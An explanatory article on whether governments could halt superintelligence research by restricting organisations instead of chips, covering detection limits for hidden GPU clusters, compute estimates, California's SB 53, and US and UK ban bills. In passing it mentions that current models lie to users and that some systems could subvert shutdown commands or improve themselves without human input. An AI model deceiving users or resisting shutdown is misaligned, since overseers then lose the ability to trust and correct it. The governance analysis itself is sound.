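# Banning AI research by restricting organisations instead of hardware: whether it could work and how it would be enforced

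## What does it mean to ban AI research by restricting organisations?

A government that wants to stop some kind of AI research can restrict hardware or organisations. Hardware control means registering AI chips, inspecting data centres, licensing exports or capping the computing power that one project may use. An organisational ban restricts what companies, universities and laboratories may advertise and publish, whom they may employ, and who may fund them. It does not restrict who may own computers.

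Most people who propose such a ban want it to cover superintelligence, an AI system that would exceed humans at most intellectual tasks and that its makers might be unable to control. No such ban is in force as of December 2026. In the United States, both chambers have sent bills to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In the United Kingdom, an MP has introduced a bill, which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes.

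### How developers make an AI system

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, rather than having developers write it out line by line. Developers set up a network of adjustable values, called weights, and feed it examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. This whole process is called a training run. In today's large systems, it sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

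Much AI research consists of finding better ways to train models. To test an idea, such as a new rule for updating the weights, a researcher trains two copies of a small model, one with the new rule and one without, and compares them. Practitioners commonly report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The benefit of some of the most important methods also changes with scale. So a team repeats the promising experiments on bigger models before it commits to the main training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The team then trains the model further to shape its behaviour, tests it and releases it.

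The chips are mostly GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first built them to draw images for games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and the same design suits physics simulations and the arithmetic of neural networks. In a narrower sense, AI chips are the GPUs and similar processors designed mainly for AI work in data centres. One of these, Nvidia's H100, is also used as a unit of computing capacity. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents has the capacity of 100 H100s, whatever chips it contains. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

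H100-equivalents measure how fast a cluster can work. Researchers measure the total work in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, 2,000 H100s need roughly 58 days to do that much work.

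Algorithmic progress, the development of better methods, reduces the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. If a new method halves the FLOP required for some level of skill, a developer with the same cluster can reach that level in half the time, or use the saved computation to reach a higher one.

Besides chips, an AI developer needs training data, money to buy the chips and pay staff, and people who can come up with good ideas and tell them from bad ones. There are fairly few such people. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for researchers relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Estimates in the draft treaty run from thousands (technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer). Developers also rely on shared knowledge, which includes published papers, released code and the tricks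 that staff take from one employer to the next.

### Conduct instead of chips

Hardware control is attractive because inspectors can find a building full of processors much more easily than they can find an idea. Data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, as Scher points out, and a handful of companies make the most advanced chips.

GPUs have many lawful uses, so a strict rule about them restricts film studios and climate scientists along with AI laboratories. A lenient rule misses a lot of research, since around half of the innovations behind two prominent models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, according to a count that Scher cites. A limit on the size of training runs therefore doesn't stop algorithmic progress, which allows more and more capable systems to be trained within the limit.

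A ban on research alone would leave a gap, because someone who already knows today's methods can train a larger system by buying more chips, without any new ideas. This is why the draft treaty combines chip controls with research restrictions, and Scher writes that neither would be sufficient without the other. Neither work proposes that an organisational ban could replace hardware controls.

An organisational ban could contain four restrictions, which a legislature could adopt together or separately.

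A restriction on advertising would forbid organisations from promoting the research or presenting themselves as doing it. Many AI laboratories say openly that they want to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A company under this restriction could not state that aim on its recruitment page. It would have to give up the aim or hide it, and hiding it would make it harder to attract staff and customers who care about it.

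A restriction on publication would ban papers, code or talks that disclose forbidden results. One version is pre-publication review, which Scher lists among ways to check compliance. A laboratory whose permitted work was close to forbidden research would send each paper to a reviewer before publishing it, and the reviewer might hold back a training method that reached the same capability with a tenth of the FLOP.

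Employment restrictions could forbid employers to pay anyone for the research, or bar particular people from the field. The American bill would ban certain violators from the AI industry for 10 years, according to The Standard.

A restriction on investment would forbid people to fund the work. The same bill would bar any person or body from funding, developing, deploying or owning superintelligence, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Chinese-language news report. On a plain reading, a venture fund that backed a start-up to build superintelligence could break the law even if the start-up had not yet bought any chips.

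These restrictions overlap. A job advertisement is both advertising and a step towards employment, and a published result helps a company recruit and raise money. All four work by making people less willing to take part openly, so their effectiveness depends on how much the research needs open participation.

### The 2024 question

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (TsviBT, 2024) was an early attempt to think about a ban that doesn't rely on restricting chips. TsviBT asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, what a government could do to halt AGI research if there were real political support for it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, but TsviBT was asking about research aimed at something stronger, artefacts "more capable in general than humanity".

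TsviBT wanted a policy against AGI research specifically, so the post rules out the usual answers, such as restrictions on chip exports to China, inspections of large computing clusters and safety tests for commercial systems, which all slow AI down in general. It gives three examples of laws that would fit. The law could forbid people to write AGIs, to conspire to write them, or to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making them. Only the last concerns organisations, and it is also the easiest to check, because the evidence is a document that the employer wrote.

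TsviBT argues that making the research illegal would slow it even if people could physically evade the ban. Researchers generally want to work on ideas they can publish and to do something their society regards as good, or at least neutral, and a law would take away both. TsviBT adds that if the FBI felt it had a mandate to investigate attempts at AGI, that might also chill the research, even if agents had to find some loosely related crime to charge.

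TsviBT offers this argument as a conjecture and opens the post by disclaiming any knowledge of policy. The post's comparisons give the argument mixed support. Laws against hacking presumably stop some pupils from breaking into their school's grades database, but software piracy has continued despite being illegal. The mechanism should work best on people who have other attractive job options and build their careers on publication, which describes many academic and industrial researchers. It should work less well on staff who already keep their methods confidential, and hardly at all on scientists in a secret state programme, because their colleagues and government approve of their work.

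The argument is about human motives, which has become a bigger complication since 2024. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. An AI system has no publication record to protect, and anyone who holds a copy can make more. Scher thinks this is partly offset because monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

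TsviBT draws a comparison with an imaginary company, "Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc.", which hires nuclear scientists with the express goal of blowing up a city. The police would presumably close it well before anyone smuggled uranium, even if the staff had only done theory on a whiteboard. A respondent with a background in English law thought AGI research was different, because the bomb company is criminal for planning to kill people, almost regardless of the technology, and an AI company has no such plan. TsviBT then asked whether any law punishes purely intellectual work that involves no intention to commit a crime. The nearest example the respondent could find was weapons research, which is not itself illegal but soon requires permits. If that is right, existing conspiracy law would not cover AGI research, and a legislature would have to make the research itself an offence or require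 a licence for it.

TsviBT recognised that this raises the problem of defining AGI, but suggested that a vague definition might be enough. Courts already handle vague terms and hidden mental states, as when they decide whether a killer intended to kill. A later reply, *the problem with defining an agi*, argues that ordinary law can wait until after the event to define things but a ban on AGI cannot, so the law must name and prohibit the precursors that make a dangerous system possible. It also notes that a statute need not depend on intent. Under American export law, for example, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier meant to do.

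Other respondents returned to hardware. One discussion compared AI with gunpowder and with attempts by Chinese dynasties to control saltpetre, its key ingredient. The proposed equivalent for AI was parallel-processing chips, with inspectors in every factory that made them. TsviBT had excluded this kind of answer, so its appearance is some evidence that people find it hard to picture a ban with no physical object to seize.

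The most useful answer for judging a ban distinguished an American law against research carried out expressly to create AGI from a policy that results in nobody anywhere, including intelligence agencies, doing AI research that could lead to AGI. The question had treated the two as one. The respondent used encryption as an example. American export rules once succeeded in making it illegal to send software with strong encryption abroad, but they didn't stop the software from getting there.

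### Three standards of success

Between illegality in one country and complete absence everywhere there is a lot of room, and people who disagree about whether a ban "would work" often have different points in that range in mind. Three standards mark it out:

- (a) Open work by lawful organisations stops. Companies and universities under the ban no longer advertise the research, publish it, hire for it or raise money for it.
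- (b) Total progress slows substantially. This counts all the research in the world, including work that has moved abroad or gone underground, so that advances which would have taken one year take several.
- (c) No one does the research, and "no one" includes states.

A ban can close AI laboratories without stopping the research. Their staff might carry on in another country, or a foreign rival might keep going. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

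A ban can also meet (b) and fail (c). Scher informally estimates that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, which would still leave some research going on. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it assumes an international agreement with credible enforcement, so it is weak evidence about a ban in one country. If the estimate is right and progress falls in proportion to effort, a year's worth of today's progress would take between 10 and 100 years. That proportionality is doubtful, however. If many researchers now duplicate one another's work, losing nine in ten of them would reduce progress by less than nine-tenths, and AI systems could replace some of the missing labour.

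The standard a ban must meet depends on why someone wants it. If the aim is to give safety research or public institutions time to catch up, (b) is enough for as long as the slowdown lasts. Someone who thinks that a single superintelligence built anywhere would probably kill everyone needs (c) to hold, at least for the final steps towards building one, until researchers know how to do so safely.

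## How much could hardware control do, and where does it stop?

How much an organisational ban has to achieve depends on what hardware control could do alone. A hardware rule has to define which chips it covers, which is difficult because the same chips have so many uses besides AI research.

### Telling AI chips from other chips

People use GPUs to play games, render films, mine cryptocurrency, and model weather, proteins and colliding galaxies. One good gaming card can do all of this and also train a small neural network.

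In 2021 Nvidia released gaming cards that were limited to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping that miners would leave them for gamers. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months, and by May 2022 they had software that restored all of it. Ethereum mining is one specific calculation, while AI training covers a much wider range, so a manufacturer would probably find training harder to slow down without also slowing scientific work.

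A law can define AI chips by their purpose. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft for the UK Parliament, applies to computing capacity from circuits, devices or systems "designed or configured primarily" to accelerate AI workloads. "Designed" clearly includes the H100 and probably leaves out a gaming card, but "configured" covers gaming cards once someone has wired a few dozen together to train models. The definition therefore depends on actual use, which a sales record doesn't show. A shop that sells forty gaming cards doesn't know whether they will render a film or train a network. Under the draft, suppliers that the government designates would have to register who gets AI computing capacity, how much, and, as far as they know, for what purpose. The government would designate the largest suppliers first, so a small cluster of gaming cards would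 probably escape notice.

American export controls measure the chip instead. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales to China and some other countries of chips that exceed "specified performance thresholds", according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the export-control office of the US Commerce Department.) The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also uses:

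TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each number multiplied)

The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) rewrote the US export-control entry for advanced chips to take account of both performance and purpose. The entry covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, whatever its maker intended. Below 4,800, it covers only chips that are designed or marketed for data centres and have enough performance for their area. Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the rule restricted it along with the H100. Nvidia then sold a slightly slower version in China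 with a TPP below 4,800.

Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their proposed treaty doesn't rely on one. It requires monitoring of any cluster in which the chips that could train or run AI systems add up to more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site or are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), about 48 RTX 4090s would reach the limit, so a film studio's rendering cluster could need monitoring even if it had never trained a model.

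*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a lower limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per owner. The argument is that a limit set too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. That reasoning favours lowering the limit towards equipment that many lawful users own.

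### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

A limit of 8 or 16 chips is only useful if someone can find the clusters that exceed it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied whether this is possible. They sorted the enforcement measures in eight published proposals into three groups: those that track new chips, those that find hidden ones, and those that stop misuse of chips already under monitoring. They then asked whether each group would still work as the clusters that mattered got smaller. They ran no searches themselves and based their estimates on other people's work on satellite images, cooling equipment, electricity use and chip sales.

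By one estimate, clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if the owner isn't trying to hide them. A cluster of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

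Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, roughly what 100 H100s need, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much.

The figure of 10,000 is fairly uncertain because it rests on one open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner tried seriously to conceal it.

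Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

Tracking new chips looks considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, as Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026), partly because smuggled chips may have no paperwork. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments that monitored these firms could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, where inspectors could check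 its use. This would work about as well for eight chips as for 10,000, because inspectors would follow individual chips instead of looking for buildings. If the tracking worked, governments would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the rules took effect.

Controls are least developed for consumer GPUs, which anyone can buy. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these chips out of their analysis. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists limits on consumer computing as a possible measure but rates their technological readiness as low, which on its scale means that there are not even working prototypes.

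### How many chips does research need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the source of the earlier count, in which about half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents. It lists 36 methods behind the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models that Meta and DeepSeek released openly with detailed accounts of how they made them. For each method, Barnett recorded how much hardware the researchers who introduced it had used and, where their paper gave enough information, added up the FLOP in its experiments.

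Barnett then asked how many of these methods researchers could still have developed under various limits. Limiting total computation to the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model (10²¹ FLOP in Scher's rounding), would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no FLOP. Many of these nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, although some tests needed a lot of chips for a short time. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's memory over many processors, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

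The table converts these numbers into time to make them easier to compare, assuming that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed. It leaves out the difficulty of fitting a large model onto a few chips.

| Total work | 8 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 3.6 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years | 29 days | 3 days |
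| 10²⁵ FLOP | 99 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Eight chips can finish an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP in under four days, but would need about a century for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish the larger run in about a month. Hardware control can therefore restrict large training runs, because they need clusters that inspectors have a fair chance of finding. Searching for clusters wouldn't stop a four-day experiment on eight chips, however. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

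The 1,000-chip cluster in the middle column is more worrying for a treaty, because satellites would probably miss it. It could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, which is the most the draft treaty allows for any new training run, even under supervision. In about four months it could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, so the risk comes more from companies and states than from hobbyists. Chip tracking is the main defence against it.

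Barnett's count probably understates what research uses. It leaves out unpublished failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and whatever closed laboratories keep secret. It also covers only the main phase of training, and developers now spend more on the phases that follow. But most researchers in the sample had plenty of chips and little reason to economise, so they might have managed with fewer.

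The requirements are also growing. Each year, total FLOP rose about 2.5-fold among the innovations that needed significant computation, and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold across the catalogue. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A strict limit would then hurt research more, although a cluster of 1,000 would still be well below the size that satellites reliably find.

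The computation needed for any given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, and *The Closing Window* reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. For the 10²⁵ run to fit on eight chips and still finish in a month, methods would have to become 1,250 times more efficient. That would take about six and a half years at threefold a year, and less than two at sixtyfold. The small experiments that hardware control misses help drive this improvement, so they gradually weaken control over the large runs too.

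### The case for relying on chips anyway

Some evidence suggests that small clusters matter less than Barnett's count implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various innovations to measure how much computation each saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. With generous allowances for things they couldn't test, such as better data, the total reduction at small scale was still less than a factor of 100.

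Gundlach and colleagues then compared how two designs improve with more computation. The LSTM was the standard language-model design until about 2017. The Transformer replaced it and underlies nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate that the switch to Transformers reduced the computation needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold reduction. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total improvement the researchers can reconstruct.

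If the big gains from better methods appear only at large scale, a limit on chips stops people from using the best methods to full effect. It also makes those methods harder to recognise, since they may look unimpressive in a small test. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used very small models, with at most 29 million adjustable values. They report about twentyfold progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in 25 seconds. Eight H100s reach 10²¹ FLOP in four days, which is within a factor of thirteen of the 2023 level at which they estimate savings by a factor in the thousands. A cluster that a university department could afford is therefore much closer to the large end of their range than to the small end. The extrapolation is also sensitive to how well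 the LSTM scales, and the study covers progress only up to 2023.

The Transformer shows that a method can take little compute to discover, even if its benefits come mainly at scale. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They ran on one machine with eight older-generation GPUs, and a single H100 could repeat them in a little over a day. A limit on chips would not have prevented the discovery, but it would have restricted what people did with it afterwards.

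Other work suggests that hardware limits would slow progress but not stop it. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two sizes to test innovations they expected to help at any scale and others they expected to help only at large scale. Combined, the first group cut the computation needed by up to 3.5-fold. The second group made small models worse than the baseline but matched it as the models grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding of Gundlach and colleagues but offers another possible explanation, that developers produced methods suited to large scale because they kept getting more chips. If so, researchers under a strict limit would look for methods that suit small clusters, and past progress would be a poor guide to how much they would find. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity.

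Another argument for controlling chips is that it restrains people who never agreed to it, provided that a handful of manufacturers comply. A research ban doesn't stop anyone who ignores it, and a new training method can fit on a sheet of paper. Supporters of chip control often compare AI with nuclear weapons, where the physics is widely known but most countries lack the uranium or plutonium. This is a good argument for starting with chips, but the comparison weakens over time because the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year that research continues, while a bomb always needs a minimum amount of material.

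Barnett, Scher and Abecassis make the most far-reaching claim for hardware control. They suggest that a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research, depending on how soon it began. Rival states could check compliance easily because the factories are few and large. The three call their assessments preliminary, and a delay of decades is hard to reconcile with threefold yearly gains from research, which after ten years would let existing chips do the work of almost 60,000 times as many. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

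### What an organisational ban would have to add

The main gap in hardware control is research on clusters of between eight and a few thousand chips. Detection is unreliable for the largest of these clusters and almost impossible for the smallest, but the researchers still need salaries, colleagues and money for chips, which an organisational ban would target. Alongside hardware control, the ban would aim to slow the fall in computing requirements so that the clusters that matter stay large enough to find.

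Even a partial slowdown in research could keep hardware control effective for much longer. With current methods, a large training run needs 10,000 chips for a month. If better methods cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, the same run would fit on eight chips after six and a half years. If a ban cut the rate of progress to a tenth, that would take about 65 years. Given Scher's guess about effort, a cut that deep is conceivable, though far from certain. If the rate halved, hardware control would last 13 years, which is still a useful gain for anyone who wants more time for safety research.

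An organisational ban would be much weaker without hardware control. A state that ignored the ban could buy 10,000 H100s for about $310 million and use already published methods to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month. The ban could still end open work by lawful organisations, and it might slow total progress for as long as most capable researchers respected it. But it could not ensure that nobody does the research, and with chips on open sale, even one well-funded group that ignored the ban could undo much of the delay.

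Combining hardware control with restrictions on organisations also changes whom the ban has to reach. Hardware control works best on the training runs of the largest AI companies. The harder cases are university groups, start-ups and small teams whose equipment costs a few hundred thousand dollars and looks the same whether they are working on forbidden methods or on protein folding.

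## Which organisations and which work would the ban cover?

A university group may use the same chips to improve AI training methods as to predict protein structures, so a ban has to distinguish the two by something other than equipment. Legislators could define the ban by the organisation's size, its purpose, the models it trains, what those models can do, or the topics its staff research. Each approach appears in a law, treaty or bill, and they would cover very different groups of people.

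### Six test cases

- A games studio owns 1,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, which it uses for rendering and for training small networks that sharpen images. Measured by total processing performance, it has the capacity of about 335 H100s.
- A weather service simulates the atmosphere on GPUs and trains neural networks to forecast rain.
- A university laboratory tests new training methods for language models on eight H100s and publishes the results. Nobody there is trying to build superintelligence.
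- An investment fund uses its profits and its trading computers to start an AI laboratory. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, did this in 2023 when it set up DeepSeek. It already owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100, with the capacity of roughly 3,000 H100s.
- Volunteers in a dozen countries develop open language models on donated computing power. They have no company, payroll or revenue.
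- A customer-service company runs an openly released model on rented chips and never trains one.

Which of these a ban should cover depends on its purpose. A ban meant to reach the small-scale research on general-purpose AI that hardware control misses should cover the university laboratory, the fund's AI laboratory and the volunteers, but not the other three. A legislature that only wanted to restrain the largest AI companies would choose differently.

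### Size and spending

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses training computation and revenue to define which developers it covers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. SB 53 is a transparency law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it doesn't ban any research. The same two terms appear in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which outlines a possible federal law.

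Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for regulating by organisation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Many proposals at the time applied to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. They thought training computation was a poor guide to risk, partly because developers had begun to get large gains from computation used after the main training run. A lot of risk also comes from what a company does across all its models, such as how well it guards the weights and how it uses unreleased systems. They proposed regulating the companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, which would cover all of this conduct and spare start-ups.

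Exempting start-ups makes sense for safety regulation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan were designing, but it would badly weaken a ban. SB 53's test would miss all three organisations that a ban should reach. DeepSeek-R1 took only a twenty-fifth of the computation in SB 53's threshold. A researcher at a large company could also resign, join a ten-person firm and legally continue the same work. Going by Barnett's count, a firm that small could often afford the chips.

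A test based on revenue alone would be worse, because a big university or a film group can easily take in more than $500 million a year while spending very little on AI. SB 53 avoids this by applying its revenue test only to organisations that have already trained a frontier model. A spending test would need a definition of AI research, so it would have most of the same difficulties as the other approaches.

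### Purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a ban can be defined by purpose. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Arms-control specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It lets water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. It also covers newly invented poisons, which a fixed list of forbidden chemicals would miss.

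The condition about types and quantities matters because inspectors can check it. A water company can justify holding forty tonnes of chlorine but not a kilogram of nerve agent, whatever its managers say they intended.

An equivalent AI law could forbid research intended to create superintelligence, and let a court infer that intention when an organisation's staff, data and computing power don't fit its stated purpose. The games studio would be safe, since rendering would be expected to need about 1,000 gaming cards. DeepSeek would be an easy case at first because it openly says it is pursuing AGI. TsviBT's suggested law about job descriptions is a purpose test of this kind.

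But DeepSeek could quickly rewrite its website to say that it is building a better assistant, and its chips, data and staff would fit that description. The comparison with chemical weapons fails here because nobody needs nerve agent to treat water, whereas developers would use the same training methods for a better assistant and for superintelligence, perhaps until quite late in development. The ban would not cover the university laboratory, since it never had the forbidden purpose.

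Intent is still useful as one of several grounds for an offence. It covers organisations that are open about their aims, and it puts pressure on the rest to stop recruiting and raising money by promising superintelligence.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

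The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence between the announcement and the launch. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that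 "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The change of wording matters a good deal because the September summary could have covered chatbots already on sale, along with a customer-service company that runs one. A chatbot that translates, writes essays and passes law exams about as well as an educated person arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. It is harder to argue that such a chatbot exceeds people in most domains, although this gets easier every year. "Most domains" is also hard to measure because nobody has a list of them.

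The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar particularly wanted to target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input.

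A literal reading of the deception item on that list would ban much of the industry's output, because current models already lie to their users despite their developers' efforts, as Scher and colleagues point out. Tom's Guide describes a narrower effect, saying the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on how much deception a system must show to be covered.

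The sponsors' publications also differ on what should happen to a system with a dangerous ability. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those that nobody may develop or deploy. The one-page summary instead has the new department supervise the removal of such abilities. A developer would therefore have to destroy such a model under the announcement's version, but could repair it under the summary's.

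Unlike the ban, the pause applies to models that meet technical criteria. Some reports put the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, but this is unconfirmed. The sponsors' summaries contain no figure, and Tom's Guide mentions only "certain technical requirements".

If the trigger is 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 would have needed two and a half times as much computation to reach it. The university's experiment, at 10²¹ FLOP, used a ten-thousandth of that amount. The ban would add little to hardware controls, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a cluster that inspectors have a fair chance of finding. A lower trigger would cover more laboratories but still miss most research on methods.

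Tom's Guide reports that the ban on superintelligence extends to distributing forbidden systems and that individuals without a company could face prosecution. Staying unincorporated would therefore not exempt the volunteers if their model was capable enough to fall under the ban.

### The British bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, meaning that it comes from an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government wouldn't support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security.

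The campaign group behind the bill had help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel's bill, as quoted by Out-Law, defines superintelligence in the same words as ControlAI's draft, except that it uses "capability" instead of "capabilities". The details below come from the draft.

ControlAI defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British national security because it is able to neutralise, get around or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence, so it might cover a fairly narrow hacking system but would exclude one that proved theorems better than any mathematician.

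Waiting until a system can defeat the army would be too late, so the draft also covers earlier steps. It names four "precursor skills":

1. breaking into computer systems;
2. manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
3. acquiring money and other financial resources;
4. developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

A system has one of these precursor skills only if it can use the skill independently. Its use still counts as independent if humans are involved only nominally or only carry out the system's instructions. Anyone who intentionally does work designed to improve a precursor skill materially commits the main offence, even if superintelligence never results.

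The draft also bans "precursor accelerants", scientific goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. It names one, automated AI research. This means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of the work of choosing hypotheses, designing experiments or training other systems, without a person specifying or approving each material stage in advance.

Few developers would admit to wanting any of this, so ControlAI added an offence of recklessness. A prosecutor would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. The court would presume that the risk was substantial if the work materially improved a precursor skill.

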